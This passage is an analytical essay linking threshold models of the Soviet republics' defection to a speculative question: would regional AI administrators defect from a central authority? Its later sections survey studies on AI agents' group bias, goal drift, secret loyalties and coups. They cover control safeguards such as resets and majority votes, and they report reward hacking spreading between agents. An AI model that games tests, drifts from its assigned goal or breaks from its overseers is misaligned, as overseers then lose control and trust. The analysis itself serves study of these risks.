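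The claim is hard to test because nobody can observe how Ukraine would have acted without its neighbours, but the order of events supports it. Ukraine's party leadership hardly changed its ways until late 1989, after the Baltic fronts had shown how much they could achieve, and its parliament declared sovereignty five weeks after Russia's. In December 1989 Rukh used banners to tell Ukrainians that Poland, Hungary, East Germany and Czechoslovakia had rejected dictatorship and that it was now their turn. Ukraine did have its own grievances, including Chernobyl, and a national movement in Galicia would probably have appeared anyway. But a movement that spoke for a quarter of the voters could not have made Kravchuk feel that Moscow was losing unless he also saw it losing elsewhere.

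The elections of 1990, as well as imitation, may explain why so many declarations came close together. Most republics elected new parliaments that year, and ten of the fifteen declarations followed between June and December. The new parliaments might have claimed more power at about the same time even if none had been watching the others. Both causes probably contributed. Uzbekistan's parliament, for example, had elected Karimov president in March but waited until eight days after Russia's declaration to pass its own.

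### A model with fifteen leaders

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, used simple arithmetic to show why such a process can succeed or fail by a very small margin. Each person in his model has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. At that number, the expected benefits of acting begin to outweigh the expected harms. His main example was a crowd of 100 people deciding whether to riot, but he meant the model to apply to any yes-or-no decision that depends on how many others have made the same choice.

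Suppose that fifteen republic leaders have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 14. Each leader's threshold is the number of others who must defy Moscow before he will. The leader with a threshold of 0 acts first, the leader with a threshold of 1 follows, then the leader with a threshold of 2, and after fifteen rounds everyone has acted.

If the second leader's threshold is 2 instead of 1 and the others stay the same, the first leader still defects, but no one else is willing to act after a single example. The process stops with one defector and fourteen leaders who appear loyal.

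Let F(n) be the number of leaders whose threshold is n or lower. If n leaders have acted in one round, F(n) will have acted by the next, so the process stops when F(n) = n. With the first set of thresholds, F(n) = n + 1, so one more leader acts each round until all fifteen have acted. With the second set, F(0) = 1 and F(1) = 1, so the process stops after one leader acts. The average threshold is 7 in the first set and about 7.07 in the second. An observer who interviewed all fifteen leaders beforehand would hardly have noticed a difference between the two groups.

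For six months after November 1988, the Soviet Union looked like the second group. Estonia had acted, and four sympathetic republics had backed down in front of Gorbachev. Lithuania then declared sovereignty in May 1989, although it still had only one example to follow. Its leaders' threshold had presumably fallen because Estonia's leaders had kept their jobs through the winter and Lithuanian Communists had seen candidates without Sąjūdis's support lose in the March elections. If Gorbachev had dismissed Väljas and Rüütel, he might have raised the thresholds of other republics' leaders.

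The model counts every defection equally, but Russia's declaration surely influenced other leaders more than Moldova's did. Five republics declared sovereignty in the nineteen months before Russia did, and nine in the six months after. The model also doesn't allow for leaders acting by mistake, or acting and then retreating.

Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, added uncertainty of this kind. A person's chance of acting rises smoothly as the number of others acting approaches the threshold, is 50 percent at the threshold, and never reaches zero or certainty. In simulated groups of 100, a little randomness made the result much less sensitive to one missing threshold, because someone eventually acted early and closed the gap. They mention the Soviet collapse as an event that such spontaneous starts might help explain. If the model is applied to fifteen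 leaders, the less random of its two main settings gives a leader who is one example short about a 21 percent chance of acting in any round, so the process might restart after stopping. But randomness helps less in small groups, and the first leader might back down while waiting for a second.

Granovetter also stresses that two people with the same threshold may have nothing else in common, since many combinations of drawbacks and benefits can produce it. A patriot with a lot to lose and a cynic with little to lose might both wait for three others to act first. The declarations by all fifteen republics therefore do not show that every leader wanted sovereignty, nor does the silence before 1988 show that they were loyal.

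### Russia as the dominant republic

Hale's 2004 paper is about why one republic's defection counted for so much more than the others'. Hale defines a core ethnic region as one that contains a majority of a federation's people, or whose share of the population is at least 20 points greater than the next largest region's. Russia, with just over half of the Soviet population, qualified easily. He argues that a region of this kind makes an ethnic federation fragile in three ways:

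- Its government can become a rival to the central government, because it is large enough to take over the same functions.
- Smaller regions fear it, and they doubt that the central government can protect them from it.
- Its people can easily imagine it as a country of its own, because it already has borders and institutions.

He finds all three in the Soviet collapse. During the August coup Yeltsin claimed command of the army and KGB units in Russia, and parts of the forces refused to obey the plotters. The head of a single Russian province could not credibly have made that claim. Two days after Ukraine called its referendum on independence, Yeltsin's press secretary and then his vice-president threatened territorial claims if Ukraine left, and Ukraine's leaders used the threats in their campaign. Russians also dominated the temporary government of the union, and on 30 August Kravchuk publicly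 questioned whether it could defend the interests of other republics. A separate Russia had also quickly become thinkable. In 1989 the writer Valentin Rasputin had told the Soviet parliament, as a bitter joke, that perhaps Russia should leave the union.

Hale mainly compares the Soviet Union with Russia after 1991. Russia had 32 ethnic regions, but most ethnic Russians lived in 57 other regions that shared no government except the federal one. These regions quarrelled with Moscow constantly. One newspaper estimated that up to 30 percent of regional legislation violated federal law in 2000. After the financial collapse of August 1998, more than 60 of the 89 regions adopted their own economic measures. But they could not combine, and the federal government bought off some of them with separate treaties and subsidies. Gorbachev could not divide Russia in this way because Yeltsin represented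 all of it.

Hale's brief survey of other countries points in the same direction. The Soviet Union, Yugoslavia, Czechoslovakia and Nigeria's First Republic all had a core region and failed, while India, Spain and Switzerland have no such region and have survived. Hale chose these cases because other scholars cite them often, and he presents the survey as suggestive, not as a full test.

The first of several objections to the theory comes from Hale's own earlier work. In the 1998 memo he explained Russia's survival without mentioning a core region. Russia's ethnic republics were poorer than the leading Soviet separatists and further from European markets, their people had adopted Russian more widely, and many had no foreign border. All of this was still true when he proposed the new theory, so comparing the two countries cannot isolate the effect of the core region. Hale replies that these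 factors explain only why minorities wanted to leave, whereas the Soviet Union ended because Russia's own leaders joined Ukraine and Belarus in dissolving it. This is a good answer for December 1991 but a weaker one for the preceding three years, when five republics declared sovereignty before Russia and Russian reformers borrowed the idea from them.

The timing is another problem. Russia had been the dominant republic since 1922, but it threatened the union only after the elections of March 1990 gave it a parliament that the party did not control. Hale accepts that those elections were critical. A core region may therefore be dangerous only when its leaders answer to voters, which would also explain why Soviet leaders had been so careful to deny Russia a party of its own.

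Roh puts more weight on the choices of central leaders than on how the state was divided into regions. In her view, Gorbachev's reforms weakened the centre, while Yeltsin kept Russia together by dividing potential opponents. She credits Yeltsin with breaking up the Russian-dominated territory into 57 regions, but most of those regions already existed as Soviet provinces. Because Yeltsin inherited a divided Russia, the case supports Hale's argument more than hers.

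Hale names Belgium as the exception. It has a core region but has held together, and he thinks its complex power-sharing arrangements may be the reason. Gorbachev's union treaty would have tested whether sharing power could also work in a federation that contained the whole of Russia, but the coup began the day before the first republics were due to sign it.

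## Would regional AI administrators have the same reasons and means to defect?

The leaders who took the Soviet republics away from Moscow were people, as were the police officers, bank managers and factory directors who had to decide whether to obey them. A future central authority might govern its regions through AI systems instead. Whether those systems would defect depends on their goals, what they control and who can replace them.

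The most powerful central authority imaginable is a singleton, which Bostrom defined in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. That agency can block any threat to its supremacy, including threats from inside, and it controls the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A world democracy, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could qualify. The Soviet Union did not, because it had powerful rivals abroad. Within its borders, the centre once had both powers but had lost them by the end of 1991.

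A singleton can contain many agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does, so a regional administrator could disagree with the centre without ending the singleton. The singleton would end if an administrator could keep taxes or territory against the centre's will. Bostrom thought a singleton might stay stable forever if surveillance and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges.

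No published work appears to compare AI administrators with the Soviet republics' leaders, so the comparison here is an argument by analogy. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) comes closest. It discusses whether institutions run by artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person) could last for millions of years. It cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who thought that ideological change in the Soviet Union came mainly from changes of leader, and that party members lost faith because they saw richer societies abroad. A world government run by such AI could avoid both problems, because AI systems need not age and the government would have no foreign rivals. But neither point concerns the republics, where the system's own administrators turned against it.

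### Three versions

A regional AI administrator governs a territory for the centre, or holds computing power, factories or security forces there. The centre and the regions could each be in human or AI hands, and three arrangements give quite different answers:

- Human rulers govern through AI administrators, using either one model everywhere or different models in different regions.
- An AI system at the centre governs through copies of itself.
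- An AI system at the centre leaves the regions to human governors or parliaments.

Defection needs both an incentive and an opportunity, and the leaders of the Soviet republics did not always have both at once. Kunaev's supporters had a grievance in 1986 but no chance of success. In early 1991, Ukraine's Communists had more opportunity to leave than incentive. An AI system would have an incentive to defect if breaking with the centre served its goal, whatever that goal was, even if it did not resent the centre or enjoy power.

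The table applies the six conditions that made defection easier for Soviet leaders. Its entries are judgements about systems that nobody has built.

| Condition | Human centre, AI administrators | AI centre, copies of itself | AI centre, human-run regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office with legal powers | Possible, if the law protects them | Unlikely | Likely |
| Revenue and assets | Large | Large | Small, if AI systems run the essentials |
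| Support the centre cannot withdraw | Residents, perhaps other AI systems | Other copies, at most | Voters and national feeling |
| Centre less able to dismiss or punish | Depends on who controls the hardware | Depends on who controls the hardware | Unlikely |
| Example of unpunished defiance | Could spread, especially among similar systems | Would probably move all copies or none | Could spread, as in the Soviet Union |
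| Personal stake | Only if the system's goal creates one | Only if the system's goal creates one | Yes: careers, wealth, local pride |

### Could an administrator break away?

Unlike the leaders of the Soviet republics, an AI administrator might control revenue and industry from the start, because running them would be its job. Yeltsin's officials spent months winning over bank branches and factory directors, but a system that already ran the banks and factories would not need to do this.

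This advantage shrinks if the region needs supplies from elsewhere. A region that could not make its own chips or spare parts would be as exposed as Lithuania was during the oil blockade. A cautious centre could spread production so that no region was self-sufficient. The Soviet economy was organised rather like this, and everyone suffered when deliveries between republics broke down in 1990.

Holding legal office helped republic leaders because people recognised their authority. A police chief who would never have followed a rebel might follow the chairman of parliament. For an AI administrator, any title would matter less than the power to rewrite its instructions or shut down its computers. Human rulers might still pass laws to prevent a single official in the capital from altering the administrator at will. The region's residents would have good reason to want this protection, but it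 would also give the administrator what republic leaders gained in 1990, an office that the centre could not easily take back.

Dismissing a regional AI administrator could be much easier or much harder than dismissing a republic leader was for Gorbachev. A centre that controls the hardware can replace an administrator without persuading a committee or finding a willing successor. But if the administrator's own security forces guard the computers, the centre has to send other forces to seize the computers. Some Soviet officers refused to use force against civilians in Moscow in August 1991, but automated forces on either side might not refuse.

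Human governors under a centre that relied on AI would have all the motives of the Soviet republic leaders but far less opportunity to defect. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a dominant authority could use AI systems for every task essential to its survival, so nobody could bring it down by refusing to work. It could also afford to watch everyone. In 2022, renting computing power probably comparable to that of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, and they expected the price to fall. A regional parliament could still declare its own laws supreme, as Estonia's did, but the centre's AI systems would keep collecting taxes. The region's best chance would be a centre designed to respect votes, which Finnveden and colleagues think is compatible with preventing revolutions.

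An example of successful defiance would probably affect copies of one AI model differently from Soviet republic leaders, who needed different amounts of encouragement. In the threshold model, fifteen leaders with the same threshold all act at once if they need no example, and never act if each waits for one other to go first. Governing through copies could therefore make defection rarer but more complete. The copies would not stay identical for long, however, and rulers who used a different model in each region would face something closer to the Soviet sequence.

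Systems that reason alike can also overload a shared resource without any disloyalty. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had groups of three or four agents decide separately, in repeated rounds, whether to draw on a resource of fixed capacity. Larger models overloaded it 72.5 percent of the time and smaller ones 53.8 percent, compared with roughly 26 to 31 percent for agents choosing at random. Mori and Johnson's explanation is that agents reasoning in similar ways from the same history tend to act together. The agents could not communicate, several of the models were old, and the comparison between large and small models was not fully controlled. The paper's "tribes" are types of behaviour, such as aggressive or cautious, not groups loyal to one another. Still, administrators that all drew on a common budget at the same moment could exhaust it without any of them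 intending to defect.

### What could replace voters and nations?

Human residents could influence an AI administrator much as voters influenced Soviet republic leaders, whom elections made answerable to their republics. Rulers might tell an administrator to serve the people of its region, and those people might want to pay less to the centre. The administrator could then side with its region because it was following its instructions well. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that aligning AI agents with different people does not prevent conflict if those people's interests diverge.

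It is harder to find an AI equivalent of national identity, though AI agents do sometimes favour their own group. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) put eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold, and had them share out points for ten rounds. Each agent then decided how many of ten points to keep and how many to give to a member of either group. The group's name alone produced a bias of about 2 points. The ten rounds of shared history added 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, and the bias extended to strangers with the same label.

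The agents were mainly copying what they had seen. When Chen gave them an invented history in which the groups treated each other equally, the bias almost disappeared. When the invented history showed an agent's own group favouring the other side, the agent did the same. Three of the newest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, showed almost no bias after playing the ten rounds themselves. However, GPT-6 Astra reacted strongly to an invented history of divided groups.

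Chen also gave agents the chance to join a richer group. The agents did not leave uninvited, even when moving was free, but many of those running on weaker models left once the richer group invited them. Soviet factory directors had also received an invitation before they changed jurisdiction for a lower tax rate.

A visible label can be enough to divide agents that have the same task. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, asked groups of 9 to 25 agents to agree on a leader or on which members to remove, with no reward for taking sides. When agents could see labels naming each other's supposed model family, they formed factions along those labels in all 24 experiments, including those with false labels, but they formed none in the 12 experiments without labels. Across the two games, visible labels cut the success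 rate from 96 to 81 percent.

A centre that labelled its administrators by region might encourage factions in the same way. It could also remove the labels, which Gorbachev could not do with republics named after nationalities. But both experiments used fairly small models, and a faction in a voting game is much less than a nation. Lithuanians had a language, a church and memories of an independent state, and some of them died defending a television tower. Neither experiment tested whether agents would accept a serious loss for their group.

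### Why copies might stay loyal

Soviet officials wanted promotion, security and a comfortable life, and they stayed loyal while Moscow was the best source of these. An AI administrator may not want any of them. Finnveden and colleagues think AI systems could pursue an intended goal more single-mindedly than people can, since most people always have other desires, such as status or survival. If the administrators are copies of one AI that all want the same outcome and don't care which copy brings it about, a regional copy has no reason to compete with the centre for power, as Yeltsin did with Gorbachev.

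Copies may also trust one another more easily. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can lead language models to cooperate. It measures similarity partly by how often two agents give the same answers to questions about decisions, including whether exact copies should cooperate when neither can see the other's choice. Such cooperation helps the centre only while the copies agree with it, because they could also cooperate against it.

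The centre could learn far more about an administrator than Suslov learned about Griškevičius in 1974. It could put a copy through many simulated crises, including some that offered a chance to seize power, and examine its internal computations for signs that its goal had changed. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several further safeguards:

- The centre often resets administrators to an earlier state that it has tested thoroughly.
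- Supervisors that have learned less about a region check the work of those that have learned more.
- Several copies with slightly different backgrounds judge a question independently, and the majority decides, so one copy's random error has no effect.
- An administrator that is unsure how the goal applies asks a central interpreter and does not develop its own reading.

The supervisors resemble the second secretaries, whom Moscow recalled after several years, but a centre could reset an AI supervisor every day.

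An institution could also store its data, AI systems and essential resources in many places, so that losing one region would not destroy it. The Soviet centre had no such reserve once Russia stopped paying. Such an institution would presumably avoid creating any region as large as Russia.

Finnveden and colleagues argue about what is feasible, not what is likely. They assume that people can give AI systems the goals they intend, and they mostly discuss an authority that already has uncontested military and economic power. They call their arguments about storing information and resisting outside attack solid, but they are less sure about preventing changes of goal. Their case is therefore weakest on whether an administrator that has spent years learning about its region would still share the centre's goals, which is the question that matters most here.

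The safeguards also make it harder to govern well. Finnveden and colleagues accept that a centre cannot constantly reset every system and still act competently, because governing requires knowledge of local conditions. Brezhnev's first secretaries used their long terms to build followings, and Gorbachev loosened the party's control over the republics because he wanted the economy to work better. A central authority could keep its controls indefinitely if it accepted economic stagnation, but wanting growth would give it a reason to relax them.

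### How goals could come apart

AI copies that start out alike may diverge. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, imagines a system that launches seventeen instances of itself and asks whether they are one agent or seventeen. Their behaviour may not show which, because two instances can act alike while pursuing different goals.

An administrator's own records could change how it acts. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested this with a simulated investment fund. They told each model to maximise profit, then put it under pressure to favour companies with low emissions. All the models except the oldest, GPT-4o-mini, kept almost perfectly to the goal for 30 steps. The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, and gave them its whole record. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift.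 Across all versions of the test, only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently.

In a related test, the researchers changed the written goal after 15 steps, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old one. Both models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Still, the results suggest that replacing an administrator might achieve little if its successor worked from the same files. Moscow had a similar experience in Estonia, where it replaced the first secretary but not the deputies and officials around him.

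Drift of this kind is hard to notice while it is happening. According to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), it builds up from actions that each look plausible at the time. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, attributes it partly to memory compression, which can silently erase some of what an agent has stored. Any single step in Nazarbayev's acquisition of banks, mines and factories would also have been hard to call a defection.

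Goals can conflict from the beginning if they refer to the system itself. If every copy is told to "stay in operation", each will try to protect something different. Hammond and colleagues distinguish symmetric preferences from identical ones. Two agents that each want to win the same prize have symmetric preferences and are rivals, while two members of a team that can only win together may have identical ones. If fifteen copies each try to maximise their own share of a fixed stock of computing power, one can gain only at the others' expense. Finnveden and colleagues see this problem in copies of a human brain, since each would pursue its own happiness.

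Someone could also build disloyalty into an administrator. In their 2025 work on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn of secret loyalties, in which an AI system appears to serve an institution but really serves a particular person or group. Such an administrator would have no ambition of its own, so looking for ambition would miss the problem. If every region used the same tampered model, all the administrators might change sides together. A majority vote among copies protects the centre against an error in one copy, but not against a flaw they all share.

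Distance could also weaken central control. On Earth, messages arrive almost at once unless someone cuts the connection. Between stars, a question and its answer would take years, so administrators could not rely on a central interpreter. Finnveden and colleagues think that distant colonies could still keep the original values and settle their differences by rules fixed in advance. Article 74 of the Soviet constitution was such a rule, and it failed when Moscow could no longer enforce it. Systems that had kept their original values would not need enforcement, though, so whether the rules held would depend on whether the systems' goals had already drifted.

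### Which orders are lawful?

An administrator might break with the centre even if its goal had not changed, because it could not tell who the centre was. During the coup of August 1991, a system instructed to obey the lawful central government would have had to choose among Gorbachev, Yeltsin and the plotters, and copies given different information could have chosen differently.

The same difficulty arose without a coup during the war of laws, when the Russian and Soviet parliaments passed conflicting laws and a bank manager in Russia could not obey both. An AI administrator could check the constitution more thoroughly, but the dispute was over whether the Russian or the Soviet constitution took precedence.

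This seems the most plausible way for a loyal administrator to end up working against the centre, at least under human rulers, who can have disputed elections and coups. The administrator needs no ambition, and stronger loyalty does not prevent it. A central interpreter cannot settle the dispute if the rival claimants each appoint one. An AI centre would have fewer succession disputes, but it could face the same problem if damage or a bad update left two versions of it giving orders.

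Administrators can also fail to work together even when they agree on the goal and on who is in charge. Hammond and colleagues trained one GPT-3.5 model on American driving rules, under which drivers move right for emergency vehicles, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. Together, the two models failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. GPT-3.5 is now outdated, and more capable systems could usually avoid such failures by talking to each other. But if a failure did occur, a centre that saw only the result might suspect disobedience and respond as if a region had rebelled.

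### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides experimental evidence on whether one AI system's rule-breaking encourages others. It reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, about four fifths of them running on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents solved programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions forbade them to write code just to pass the test and allowed them to stop and report the problem. In many of the experiments, they could see a record of what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it.

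The table gives the main results for GPT-5.6 Luna. They come from several experiments, so only some of the rows are directly comparable.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work in the team's record | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| A cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |
| New problem in the same conversation, after seeing an accepted cheat | 70% |
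| New problem in the same conversation, after an empty record | 32% |
| New problem for a fresh agent with only the first agent's notes | 39% |

The second and third rows matter most for the idea of governing through copies, because they show that copies can behave differently when they read different records. The agents in both rows ran on the same model with the same rule in their instructions, yet almost none of them cheated in one case and almost all did in the other.

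Teams started cheating without an example to follow. In one experiment, a third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. In another experiment without that sentence, only 4 of 68 agents cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three rounds where honest agents stayed silent, but was kept down to 12 percent where they gave warnings. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2 percent of the others. In a separate team experiment, warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat, and 82 percent of agents still cheated after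 reading one.

This somewhat resembles Estonia's effect on the other republics, whose leaders could see both the method and Moscow's mild response. In Vaid's experiments, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat reduced copying only from 96 to 68 percent. The penalty had fallen on someone else, and the agents could still see code that passed the test.

Not every model joined in. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Paglieri and colleagues studied a swarm of 100 research agents in which a way of faking proofs spread through a shared library. About 24 percent of the agents resisted by checking the fakes, warning others or filing complaints, according to the technology site tbreak, but they had no way to enforce the rules. A centre that wanted loyal administrators to restrain disloyal ones would have to give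 the loyal ones some power to do so, which could also be misused.

Agents have also organised themselves outside planned experiments. Del Giudice and colleagues mention an incident in which roughly 700 of about 1,200 separately launched agents used a shared message board to divide up roles and tasks that nobody had designed. This resembles a political movement more than copying code does. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* urges some caution about such cases. Unwanted behaviour seems to have spread through one swarm, but it is unclear how strongly. Agents probably found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may have brought together agents that were misbehaving anyway. There is no evidence so far that any of them tried to report or stop the others.

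Cheating on a programming test is still very different from political defection. Vaid's agents held no territory or resources, faced no central authority that could retaliate, and had nothing to gain beyond passing the task. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. A fresh agent that received only notes cheated barely more often than one whose predecessor had seen no cheat, which supports the case for frequent resets. Menon's models often did inherit drift, but they had received the whole record.

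The cheating agents may not have been defying anyone. In their written reasoning, they often cited the system's acceptance of the cheat as a sign that it was allowed. They had a rule against cheating and an automatic check that approved it, so they were more like the Soviet bank manager with two contradictory orders than like Yeltsin. Direct evidence on defection would have to come from agents that held valuable resources for a long time, could advance their own goals by keeping them, and expected the centre to respond. None of these experiments met all three conditions.
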